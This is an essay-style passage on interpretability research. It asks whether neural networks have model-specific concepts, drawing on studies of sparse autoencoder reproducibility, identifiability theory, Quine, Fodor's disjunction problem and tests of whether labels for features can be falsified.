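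Davidson's argument has less force against the possibility of a few strange concepts in an otherwise familiar system. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so they should have much in common with us. Researchers can also look inside a model, whereas Davidson's interpreter could observe only speech and behaviour. Suppose a network has learned that red squares are heavy and now predicts that blue circles are heavy too. It might have a concept of shape and an odd belief about blue things, or it might have the concept $m$. Its predictions fit both explanations, but changing its internal states one at a time could show which is right.

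### Do the unfamiliar features combine?

According to Boge, a concept differs from a proxy mainly in its connections to other concepts. He draws on Newen and Bartels, who studied the case of Alex, a parrot that could say whether two objects, even unfamiliar ones, were the same in colour or in shape. They proposed that having a concept of one colour requires concepts of a contrasting colour and of two contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes. The colours must combine with the shapes but not with each other.

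Model B's parts, $c$ and $m$, meet this requirement as well as colour and shape do, so it doesn't favour human concepts. Newen and Bartels also require that a concept not depend on the immediate stimulus, but a table of four objects can't show that a concept meets this condition.

The real cases provide much less evidence. Schut and colleagues found each AlphaZero concept by solving a separate problem. They observed that AlphaZero combines familiar chess ideas in unusual ways, but this doesn't show that any of the unfamiliar ideas can be combined. A direct test would be to add two of the new concept vectors to AlphaZero's activations at once and check whether its plans reflect both.

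Lomasov and colleagues suggest that their chess model lacks "compositional understanding", because their probes did worse on Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start in random places. For knight outposts, the accuracy of their best method fell from 84% to 72%. But testing human concepts one at a time in unfamiliar positions doesn't show how concepts combine. The adversarial features don't show this either, since a texture can help to predict a label without combining with anything.

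New words should do better, because they can appear in ordinary sentences. Hewitt and colleagues count this among the main advantages of new words, noting that "house" gives us "houseboat" and "courthouse". These words do work in prompts, but to show that $\text{good}_M$ has a constant meaning, researchers would also need to test it in phrases such as "not $\text{good}_M$" and "$\text{good}_M$ but brief". Passing these tests would still leave open whether the model's own standard of quality combines with anything when no one has named it, because the researchers trained the embedding and the grammar came from English.

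Systems that invent their own codes come closer to a real test. Pierucci and colleagues cite two studies of AI agents that learned to communicate to solve a shared task. Mordatch and Abbeel found that structured, compositional communication can emerge. Kottur and colleagues found codes that worked almost perfectly but were hard to interpret and not compositional from a human point of view. Those codes may have had no reusable parts, since a separate signal for each object is enough when there are few objects. Or they may have been like model B's code, which seems irregular only when described in terms of colour and shape.

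Pierucci and colleagues propose testing features inside a single model by checking whether a fixed operation on two unfamiliar representations reliably produces a third in new contexts. They have not run this test, and nobody seems to have run it on a feature that people can't describe.

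## Is there one correct set of features inside a model?

Before we can test whether two unfamiliar features combine, we have to find them. Individuating concepts separately for each model seems to make this easier, because the concepts don't have to match another system's. But it assumes there is a fact about which concepts each model has. We can test that assumption by analysing the same model twice. If two equally careful analyses produce different lists of features, either the method is unreliable or the model has no single correct list.

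Researchers also disagree about what counts as a feature. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), "feature" may refer to a neuron, a direction, an entry in an SAE's dictionary or a component of a circuit. Most of the evidence concerns dictionary entries, because it is easy to train a second SAE on the same activation vectors and compare the two.

### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

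An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a list $z$ with one number for each feature. Its decoder then reconstructs the vector as $b+Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $b$ is a fixed vector. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common training objective:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[\lVert h-b-Dz\rVert^2+\lambda\,\Omega(z)\big]$$

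The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that aren't sparse, often by adding up the activations in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. ReLU SAEs work this way. TopK SAEs instead keep the $k$ largest activations for each input and set the rest to zero. Neither version refers to the concepts the network uses, so Lamsiyah and colleagues treat recovering a particular underlying structure as a separate result that researchers have to check.

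Two different dictionaries can do equally well on this objective. Suppose that a network represents six hours of the day as points on a clock face, at 12, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 o'clock, each at distance 1 from the centre. One dictionary contains the directions towards 12, 4 and 8. It needs one feature for each of those hours and two for each hour in between. For example, 2 o'clock is the sum of 12 o'clock and 4 o'clock:

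$$(0,\,1)+\left(\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},\,-\tfrac12\right)=\left(\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},\,\tfrac12\right)$$

Another dictionary contains the directions towards 2, 6 and 10, and builds each of the other three hours from two of them. Both dictionaries reconstruct every hour exactly with an average of 1.5 active features.

A typical SAE encoder is too simple to compute these codes exactly, but this limitation affects both dictionaries equally. Turning the clock face by two hours turns one dictionary into the other and leaves the set of six points unchanged, so for any encoder for the first dictionary there is an equally good one for the second. Which dictionary an SAE learns will depend on its random starting point, even though every direction in one is at least 60° from every direction in the other.

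### The same model with a different random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often this kind of disagreement happens. They trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights. In their first experiment, both SAEs saw the same data in the same order.

The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they first had to match features between dictionaries. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder's directions, which affect when a feature is active, and once on the decoder's, which determine what the feature adds to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least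 0.7 in each.

SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Most features had either a close counterpart or a poor one, so the low percentages aren't due to many near misses.

Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend better than one that falls to zero, though nine SAEs are not many to extrapolate from.

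Some of the unmatched features had clear interpretations. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in the other SAE seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. So a feature can be interpretable even if a second SAE doesn't find it. Automatic labelling can even produce plausible descriptions for networks with random weights.

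Agreement across seeds also depended on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, ReLU and gated SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared, but they used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries. Agreement also rose with longer training and fell when the dictionary was larger or more features were active at once.

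Another kind of SAE might have given a figure other than 30%, so part of the disagreement must come from the method rather than from Llama. But greater agreement doesn't make the ReLU features more correct, because a method can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

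### Larger dictionaries and basic units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) varied the dictionary size instead of the seed. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested for completeness by training eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moving features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these features made the smaller SAE's reconstruction worse because they duplicated what was already there, but others improved it. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. When that feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by about twice as much as the larger one's. Small SAEs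 therefore leave features out, but they would do so even if there were one correct list with a million entries.

The evidence about atomic units is harder to reconcile with a single correct set of features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with room for nine can have a feature for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. The SAE's training objective rewards sparsity, so it favours the nine combinations over the six parts. An SAE could therefore hide the division into colour and shape that someone studying compositionality is looking for.

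Leask and colleagues looked for hidden combinations among the features of one SAE by training a second SAE on their directions. The second SAE rewrote the 49,152 directions using a dictionary of 2,304 directions. A feature for Albert Einstein was broken down into directions for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

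These parts are informative, but the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. The direction for Einstein might also be close to the one for scientists because the model treats him like other scientists, not because it builds his direction from theirs. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

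Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list of $M$, and prove that under certain conditions no other list describes the vectors as compactly. To describe every vector exactly, any other list must use at least $K$ features for some inputs, and any shorter list must use at least $2K$.

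One condition is that the features vary independently in strength. If a vector can mix blue and square in infinitely many proportions, no single "blue square" direction can describe all the mixtures. If colour and shape are only on or off, the condition fails and the nine combinations remain a possible alternative to the six parts. Another condition is that no small group of directions cancels out. The clock dictionaries fail this one because the directions towards 12, 4 and 8 add up to zero.

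Real SAEs probably have too few features to list everything a model represents. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs with suitable sparsity should recover the most common features first. Their example is a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day. He could save a word by coining "sidewalktree", but he would then struggle to describe a tree anywhere else. On this theory, small SAEs learn some blended features like this, and larger SAEs separate them into their parts.

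Tests of the theory used two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in 4,096-feature dictionaries had close matches in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 features. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variance, the median overlap was 1%.

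Feature splitting may also be less of a problem than it had seemed. As small dictionaries grew, a feature for text beginning with "a" became harder to find, apparently because it had split into features for "ab", "ap" and so on, but it returned in still larger dictionaries. The feature no longer became harder to find when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use more features at once, which suggests that overly sparse codes had caused the problem.

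These results are good evidence that larger SAEs don't simply split every feature that smaller ones find. They don't establish a complete list of features, since the roughly 3,000 persistent ones would fill only about 2% of the largest dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues also point out that a feature's recurrence doesn't show what it means.

### What the unstable features have in common

A feature that appears in only one SAE might be noise, or it might be one of several ways to describe something that every SAE finds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, using different seeds. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

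On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The average is well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but it comes from a different model and a smaller dictionary, and this test compared only decoder directions.

The researchers compared stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. They removed features of each kind and measured the damage. Unstable features are active less often, so they removed four of them for every stable one. Even so, removing the unstable features did far less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word). Automatic descriptions of the unstable features used the word "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11%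 for the stable ones.

The features that Paulo and Belrose could not match may therefore matter less than we would expect from their number. But Gerasimov and colleagues measured average effects, and a feature that matters only in rare situations would also have a small average effect.

Although individual features rarely reappeared from one SAE to another, together they spanned similar directions. The clock shows how this can happen, since its two dictionaries share no directions but span the same plane. Circles also occur in real models. Leask and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues, in which a group of SAE features in GPT-2 represents the days of the week as a cycle.

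The shared space in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane, though. By one measure of effective dimension, the unstable features filled about 60% of the available dimensions and the stable ones about 80%. A space with hundreds of dimensions is too large to plausibly be a single concept. The finding shows that unstable features aren't random, but researchers would have to divide the space into much smaller subspaces, each with its own content, before they could call these subspaces the model's units.

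Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that good performance doesn't guarantee reproducible features. They trained SAEs on small amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on activations from 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference. But in one set of SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features met a strict standard for matching the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million.

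Tests of usefulness did not reveal the difference either. A single feature in a small-data SAE often detected a given concept about as well as one in the reference SAE, and automatic descriptions were sometimes more accurate for the small-data SAEs. Researchers therefore have to measure reproducibility directly.

*PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve physics equations. Dictionaries from different seeds matched poorly, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.35, and *PhysSAE* treats them as equally valid ways to decompose the same space. But its measure of how localised the causal effects are was stable when the physics networks were retrained from different seeds. Some claims about how a network works may therefore hold even if nobody can agree on a list of features.

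### What would guarantee a unique answer?

Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features as the amounts grow, if four conditions hold. The SAEs must have the same objective, the data must represent the full range of activations, training must come close to the best possible solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features, apart from their order. The last condition is called identifiability, and more data or better training can't make it hold. For example, even a perfect search would give no basis for choosing between the two clock dictionaries.

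*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* studies when identifiability holds. It treats concepts as hidden variables that produce activations. An account of a model then has two parts: how often each concept occurs and how concepts turn into activations.

Suppose we observe two activation patterns, $u$ and $v$, equally often. One explanation is that there are two equally common concepts, one always producing $u$ and the other always producing $v$. Another is that a concept $a$ is present three quarters of the time and a concept $b$ the rest of the time. Concept $a$ produces $u$ two thirds of the time and $v$ otherwise, while $b$ always produces $v$. Both explanations fit the observations perfectly, since $\tfrac34\times\tfrac23=\tfrac12$. But when we see $v$, we know exactly which concept is present under the first explanation, whereas $a$ and $b$ are equally likely under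 the second.

To get a unique answer, we have to restrict which accounts we allow. We do this by making assumptions about how often concepts occur and about how they produce activations. A recoding is a rule that translates the concepts of one account into those of another. According to the framework's main theorem, the concepts are identifiable if the only recodings that respect both sets of assumptions are trivial relabellings.

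Model A, which represents four objects by colour and shape, is a small example. If we assume that the objects are equally common and that two independent yes-or-no concepts describe them, all 24 ways to assign the four codes to the objects fit, including the one that replaces shape with $m$. If we also assume that each activation vector is a sum of one vector per concept, only eight of the 24 fit, and they differ only in which concept comes first and which value we call 1. So colour and shape are the unique answer for A, just as colour and $m$ are for B.

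But the theorem guarantees a unique answer only if its assumptions hold. If a network doesn't build its vectors by adding one part per concept, we can't use the theorem to identify its concepts.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that even with a known dictionary, we can be sure of recovering the right code only under conditions such as low similarity between the dictionary's directions. It reports that little is known about whether SAEs learn such dictionaries. It also argues that the usual, nearly linear encoder is too simple to find the best sparse codes. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) responds to the encoder problem by computing a sparse code separately for each input, and aims to find more consistent concepts this way.

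Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, make the stronger claim that the right kind of SAE can identify a network's fundamental units. They define atoms as directions that reconstruct each activation vector with at most $K$ active at once, and that are different enough to tell apart. The similarity between any two atoms, measured in a way adapted to the network's own activations, must be below $1/(2K-1)$. This limit is a third when $K=2$ and about 0.01 when $K=50$.

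Hu and colleagues proved that SAEs with activation thresholds can find such atoms under suitable conditions. They then tested a version that learns its thresholds and allows negative activations. It had the best average scores for reconstruction and what they call stability in all eight combinations of model and dataset, and its stability score was always above 98 out of 100.

Stability here means that the directions in one dictionary are distinguishable from one another. A dictionary can be stable in this sense even if a second run would find different directions. For example, if activations are spread evenly over a plane, any two perpendicular directions reconstruct them perfectly and are as distinguishable as possible, so infinitely many dictionaries get perfect scores. High scores show that an SAE has found a good set of units, but we would need to compare SAEs trained with different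 seeds before concluding that it has found the only one.

Hu and colleagues also compared their atoms with HowNet, a database in which experts break human concepts down into basic units of meaning. A few atoms matched one of these units, but more often several atoms from different layers together represented one. If the atoms are real, the model's parts are mostly finer than the experts' units.

### Noise, subspaces or no fact to find

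There are three ways to explain why SAEs find different features in the same model. SAE training may be too noisy to find the correct features reliably. The model's units may be subspaces, so that different SAEs learn different directions within the same subspace. Or there may be no fact about which features the model has.

Noise clearly explains part of the disagreement, since agreement depends on the amount of data, the length of training and the type of SAE. Training can also fail to recover features that are known in advance. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues with 128 such features, in which TopK SAEs recovered 98% of them when 20 were active at a time but only 23% when 50 were. If noise were the whole explanation, agreement should approach 100% as methods improve. Gerasimov and colleagues took a step in this direction by building new dictionaries from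 the features that recurred most often across seeds. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs.

If the units are subspaces, better training will not make the individual directions agree, but the same small subspaces should keep appearing. An intervention that moves an activation vector gradually around the clock face can provide further evidence. If the model's answers change smoothly from one hour to the next, and no direction is special, the plane is a better unit than any set of directions in it. If later layers respond differently to 12, 4 and 8 than to the hours in between, the first dictionary is right.

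The idea that there may be no fact to find comes from W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist unable to tell whether "gavagai" meant *rabbit* or *undetached rabbit part*. As *Concept Alignment* (2024) explains, Quine thought that infinitely many interpretations would fit everything the linguist could observe of the speaker's behaviour. He concluded that translation is indeterminate, meaning that no further fact makes one interpretation correct. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares the linguist's position to that of engineers trying to work out what a machine's internal categories refer to.

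*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) describes Quine's indeterminacy as a case of non-identifiability, because the same observations are compatible with different interpretations. The comparison is useful, but there can still be a fact about which interpretation is correct when the observations don't settle it. Gerasimov and colleagues ran SAEs on artificial data whose features they had chosen, so there was a correct answer. The SAEs recovered the right subspace but not the individual features.

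To conclude that there is no fact about which set of features is correct, we also need a view about what could make one correct. Quine thought that meaning could not depend on anything beyond what people do and are disposed to do. The argument is stronger for a network in one respect, because researchers can examine every weight and activation as well as the behaviour. If two dictionaries accounted equally well for all of that, nothing inside the network would favour one of them. Something outside it, such as its training data, still might if a concept's content depends on its causes.

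Some indeterminacy would be harmless. Peng and colleagues give a case in which one feature is active whenever another is. Let $a$ be a direction for dogs and $p$ a direction for poodles, and suppose that a text about poodles produces $2a+p$. We can also write this vector as $3a+(p-a)$, with $p-a$ as the poodle direction. Both descriptions use two features, and if we rewrite every vector this way, each feature remains active on the same texts. If concepts that apply to the same things are the same concept, the two dictionaries contain the same two concepts. The two poodle directions would still steer the model differently, because adding $p-a$ also weakens the dog direction.

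The two clock dictionaries group the hours differently, but a description of the whole circle explains both. A stronger case for indeterminacy would need two dictionaries that share no underlying structure and whose features are active on different inputs, as shape and $m$ are. None of these studies has produced such a pair for a language model, and most of them compare dictionaries by their directions and how well they reconstruct activations. A better test would use two conflicting dictionaries to predict the effects of the same interventions on new inputs. If one predicted better, that would be a reason to prefer its features. If they repeatedly predicted equally well, and no shared subspace explained why, that would be evidence that there is no fact about which set is correct, though a later test might still favor one.

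## When is a claim about a model's own concepts unfalsifiable?

We can compare the predictions of two dictionaries only if somebody has stated what each feature predicts. Those predictions are harder to state for a model-specific concept than for a familiar one. If a feature labelled "horse" responds to a cow, the label appears to be wrong. But anyone who thinks each model has its own concepts can reply that the feature never represented horses as we think of them. That reply may be true, or it may just protect the claim from any result that could count against it.

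### Two ways to save a label

Suppose researchers look at the pictures that activate a feature most strongly, see only horses, and label the feature "horse". Someone then finds that a cow in a dark field also activates it. The researchers reply that the model has a concept of its own, HORSE\*, which covers horses and cows at night. When a moose in fog activates the feature too, they extend HORSE\* to cover that. If they would do this for every exception, HORSE\* comes to mean "whatever activates the feature". The claim that the feature represents HORSE\* then means only that the feature is active when it is active, which is also true of any feature in a network with random weights.

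Researchers could instead keep the human label and say that the network mistook the cow for a horse, as a person might. That is reasonable for a single mismatch, but if every mismatch counts as a mistake, any label fits any feature. We could say that the feature represents lighthouses and that the network is very bad at recognising them. Treating every mismatch as a mistake would also hide a real model-specific concept. The property $m$, which groups a red square with a blue circle, would look like the concept of shape applied with many mistakes.

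Philosophers call the choice between these answers the disjunction problem. Jerry Fodor discussed it in the 1980s as a difficulty for theories on which a mental symbol means whatever causes it. Horses cause people to think "horse", but so do cows on dark nights. If the symbol means whatever causes it, it means *horse or cow at night*, and someone who sees a cow at night and thinks "horse" has made no mistake. To say that the symbol means only *horse*, we need a reason to exclude the cows.

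Fodor himself answered that cows at night cause the thought only because horses do, and not the other way round. Someone who learned to tell the animals apart in the dark would stop having the thought in response to cows but would still have it in response to horses.

We can test this with an experiment. Suppose the network takes in sound as well as pictures and can recognise mooing, and we add mooing to the dark field. If the feature represents horses, evidence that the animal is a cow should make it less active. If it represents horses-or-cows-at-night, it should stay active, because a cow at night is one of the things it represents. Either answer is testable as long as its supporters say in advance which result they expect.

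*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* follows a 2023 paper by Harding, which says that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. To test the last condition, researchers copy the relevant information from an input that has the property into one that lacks it, then check whether the model treats the second input as if it had the property.

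This excludes "whatever activates the feature", since a feature with that content could never misrepresent anything. But it doesn't decide between HORSE and HORSE\*. If we copy the activations for a horse into the model while it processes a picture of a lorry, and it then treats the lorry as a horse, a defender of HORSE\* can say that it treats the lorry as a horse or a cow at night. To decide between the two labels, we need cases where they lead to different predictions, as with the mooing.

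### What an exception costs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, count an explanation as valid in mechanistic interpretability only if it is falsifiable, that is, it makes testable predictions. It must also concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to real things inside the network, and trace causes step by step. More than one explanation can meet these conditions. They mention two teams who studied the same algorithmic task and gave incompatible explanations of the same model, each of which appeared valid.

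They therefore add further criteria, one of which comes from the physicist David Deutsch. A good explanation should be hard to vary, so that nobody can easily adjust it to fit awkward results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this as a score,

$$hv(E)=\log \text{Acc}(E)-k(E),$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability of the observed data if explanation $E$ is true, and $k(E)$ measures how complex $E$ is, for instance by the length of its description. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score.

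The score favours revisions that describe a pattern in the errors over revisions that list exceptions. Suppose that researchers check the horse label on 1,000 pictures and it gives the wrong prediction for ten, all of them cows at night. If we treat its predictions as 99% reliable, each wrong one lowers the first term, accuracy, by $\log_2(0.99/0.01)\approx 6.6$ bits relative to a right one. Picking out one of 1,000 pictures as an exception takes $\log_2 1000\approx 10$ bits, so listing an exception adds more complexity than accuracy and lowers the score. Adding "or a cow at night" to the label corrects all ten predictions and gains about 66 bits of accuracy, so it raises the score if the phrase takes fewer than 66 bits to state.

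The length of a description depends on the vocabulary, a problem that Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle also brought out. "Cow at night" is short in English, but a model-specific concept may have no short English description, so the score favours human labels. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations* accepts something like this when it calls explanations theory-laden, meaning that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts the interpreter starts with. The bias shrinks if the new concept $m$ explains many things, because we have to define it only once. Ten exceptions to one label might not justify a new concept, but they would if the same pattern appeared in a thousand features.

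The score also uses only data that the researchers already have. Adding "or a cow at night" guarantees that the explanation fits those ten pictures, whether or not the next cow at night activates the feature. A better test of HORSE\* is Ayonrinde and Jaburi's separate criterion of fruitfulness, which is the probability that an explanation assigns to data that nobody could consult when devising it.

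Researchers also need to decide how many misses they will tolerate before they see the results, because someone who chooses the tolerance afterwards can pass any label. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations* cites a remark by Dmitry Vaintrob that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. A label that is right 99% of the time may be good enough for a rough summary but not for a safety guarantee.

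### Tests that a wrong claim can pass

A correct prediction is weak evidence if a false claim would have led to it too. Several common tests in interpretability have this weakness.

SAEs have too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers use automated interpretability, in which a language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it. In fuzzing, a common way to score the description, another language model judges whether the tokens marked in a text fit it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this to SAEs trained on networks that had learned nothing. These were Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose weights had been replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the largest model, the scores for the trained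 and randomised networks overlapped. The gap was clearer in the smaller models.

As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent input. The scores fell almost to chance. Fuzzing therefore does detect something, but what it detects can be a regularity of the text that survives in a random network. Such a network still gives the word "the" the same starting vector every time, and an SAE can pick that up. In the randomised networks, features at all depths tended to respond to just one or a few tokens, whereas in the trained ones, features in later layers responded to more varied tokens. The descriptions of the random networks' features may have been accurate, but they were not evidence that the network had learned a concept.

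A test can give a high score even when the scorer ignores the feature's description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests of 500 features in the small version of GPT-2, stored on Neuronpedia, a public database of features. The texts that activated a feature were 17-token extracts, usually centred on the token that activated it most strongly, so the ninth token was nearly always marked. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without reading any description, scored 0.979 on a scale where chance is 0.5. The language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838.

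Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. With the marks in the non-activating texts placed at random, the rule still scored 0.880. This doesn't show that the language models used the shortcut, and they rarely followed it in the few cases where it would have given the wrong answer. But a high score on these tests doesn't necessarily mean that a description is right. A simple control is to shuffle the descriptions among the features. On extracts cut at random points, one scoring model's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the features' real activity when it had each feature's own description, and at 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled.

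An accurate description may also fail to single out the feature it describes. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels and gave 101 of the features the label "plural nouns". On average, knowing a feature's label leaves about as much uncertainty about which feature it is as a choice among seven features.

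This sample probably exaggerates the problem, since nearly all of the most common labels concern grammatical number or gender. Features in different layers might also have the same content, in which case they should share a label. But the experts' notes describe some of the "plural nouns" features as active in algebra and others as active in scientific texts, so at least some of them respond to different things. McCann proposes a discrimination score, which he has not yet tested. For each feature, he would find others that are active on similar texts, then collect texts that activate one feature of a pair but not the other. A judge given the first feature's description would then try to pick out the texts that activate it. If the description fits both features equally well, the judge will be right about half the time. The same method could test HORSE\* against HORSE.

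*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests three baselines that have random values in the SAE rather than in the language model. In the first, the feature directions are random and stay fixed during training. In the second, the encoder is random, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each feature. In the third, the directions can move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The table compares these baselines with fully trained SAEs.

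| Test | Trained SAEs | Partly random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The results show that a good score on these tests is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. The last row matters most for this conclusion, because editing is an intervention, and one might have expected intervention tests to be harder to pass by accident. The results don't show that random features are as good as learned ones, because the baselines are only partly random. An SAE with fixed directions still learns when to use each one, and the third kind of baseline can turn each direction by up to 37°, which leaves a lot of room for learning.

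Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the features; one of them found only three. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK found 43% and the other types found between 7% and 9%, although all of them explained about 71% of the variance.

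### How flexible can an interpretation be?

Causal abstraction looks like a much stricter test. Researchers propose an algorithm that they think the network uses and an alignment map, which translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables. They take the value of one variable from another input, put it into the network, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

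*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the map can be of any kind, some map will align any network perfectly with any algorithm, so this test cannot rule out any algorithm. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs produce different internal states. The paper also reports alignment accuracy above 80% for networks with random weights.

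Model B, which has no separate part for shape, shows how this can happen. Suppose we claim that B uses colour and shape, as model A does, and choose a map that reads colour from the first number and reads "square" whenever the two numbers differ. To turn a red circle, (0, 0), into a blue circle under this map, we have to change both numbers, because changing only the first would also change the shape. This gives (1, 1), B's code for a blue circle. Every such intervention gives the result that model A's algorithm predicts, so our claim about B gets a perfect score, even though the map computes the shape and B may never do so.

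This trick fails if only linear maps are allowed, because no linear map can extract shape from B's two numbers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* confirms that such a restriction avoids the general problem. But the restriction might be wrong. If a later layer of B compared the two numbers to find the shape, the non-linear map would describe something the network uses, and a linear test would miss it.

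How much a linear test would miss depends on how many of a network's features are directions. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the idea that features are directions. According to the essay, there is good support for the weak version, that some or many of a network's features are directions, but the strong version, that all or nearly all of them are, is speculative.

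The strong version, which says that every piece of knowledge must have its own direction, can also be protected from counterevidence. Language models can recall many facts for which nobody has found a feature. A defender can reply that the missing features exist but the dictionary was too small, and can repeat this reply if a larger dictionary also lacks them. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the essay suggests that a system can instead have knowledge tacitly, as a disposition to behave in certain ways, without any internal item that represents it. For example, a chess program might always move its knights correctly even though nothing inside it represents the rule.

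The essay also gives reasons to doubt that every feature has a simple meaning that can be found from the inputs that activate it. Computer programs often use a counter to track how many times they have repeated a step. A network might have something similar, and it would look meaningless to anyone who compared it only with inputs and outputs. The essay reports features in small Pythia models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses, but the examples with the highest activations suggested a narrower role. It concludes that a feature's meaning is its use in the network.

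This gives HORSE\* nontrivial content, which researchers have to test by intervening on the network. If later layers process cows at night exactly as they process horses, that supports HORSE\*, and any difference counts against it.

### What interventions can establish

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that interpretability researchers often base causal claims on correlations. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of question. The lowest rung is about which things occur together, the middle one is about what happens if we change something, and the highest is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one.

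Their example is refusal. A probe might predict refusals from a layer's activations even if those activations don't cause the refusals, because an earlier layer might hold some other concept that affects both. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the activations do affect refusal under the conditions tested, but the effect may not hold for new kinds of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals).

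A description that predicts only when a feature is active is the weakest kind of claim about a model's concepts. Pierucci and colleagues mention experiments by Menon and colleagues on artificial languages, in which SAE features matched recognisable properties of the input but had little effect on what the network did. Even an accurate list of everything that activates such a feature would not describe a concept that the network uses.

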